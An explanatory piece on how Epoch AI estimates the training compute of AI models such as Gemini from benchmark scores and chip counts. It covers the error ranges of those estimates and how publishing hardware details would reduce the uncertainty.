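To estimate compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. It tested the method by leaving out known models and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

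Epoch AI did not use the method for the newer Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the time Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro, developers could get the same performance from less training compute, so its scores would probably have led to an overestimate of its training compute. Gemini 2.5 Pro also uses extra compute while answering, which raises its scores without extra training.

Chip totals can help rule out impossible estimates of a training run's size, but they don't identify the actual size. If Google had trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra only on TPU v4s, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would have needed about 53,000 chips for 100 days. Epoch AI's data suggest that Google received about 260,000 v4s between October 2022 and September 2023. If it had used all of them for the same period, the run could have been five times as large.

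The range for a newer run is wider. Google DeepMind probably used 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it put 10–40% of them into a run lasting 90 to 180 days, at 30–50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the run could total anywhere from about 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

This problem will affect more models as developers use more TPUs. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, according to the newsletter article *Gemini 3 isn't just the top model, it's rewriting AI infrastructure*. That identifies the type of hardware but not the number of chips, the TPU generation or the length of the run.

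Missing figures also affect claims about which model was first to reach a given training scale. Epoch AI describes Grok-3 as the first model in its dataset to exceed 10^26 FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. These counts include only models whose training compute it can estimate, so a Gemini model could have passed 10^26 FLOP earlier without being counted. Even at the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably exceeded it and 22 more that might have.

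Google could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the type and number of chips and the length of the training run. Outsiders would still have to guess the utilisation, but Epoch AI considers the resulting estimates of training compute accurate to within a factor of three. When it also has to guess the hardware and duration, it usually allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction.
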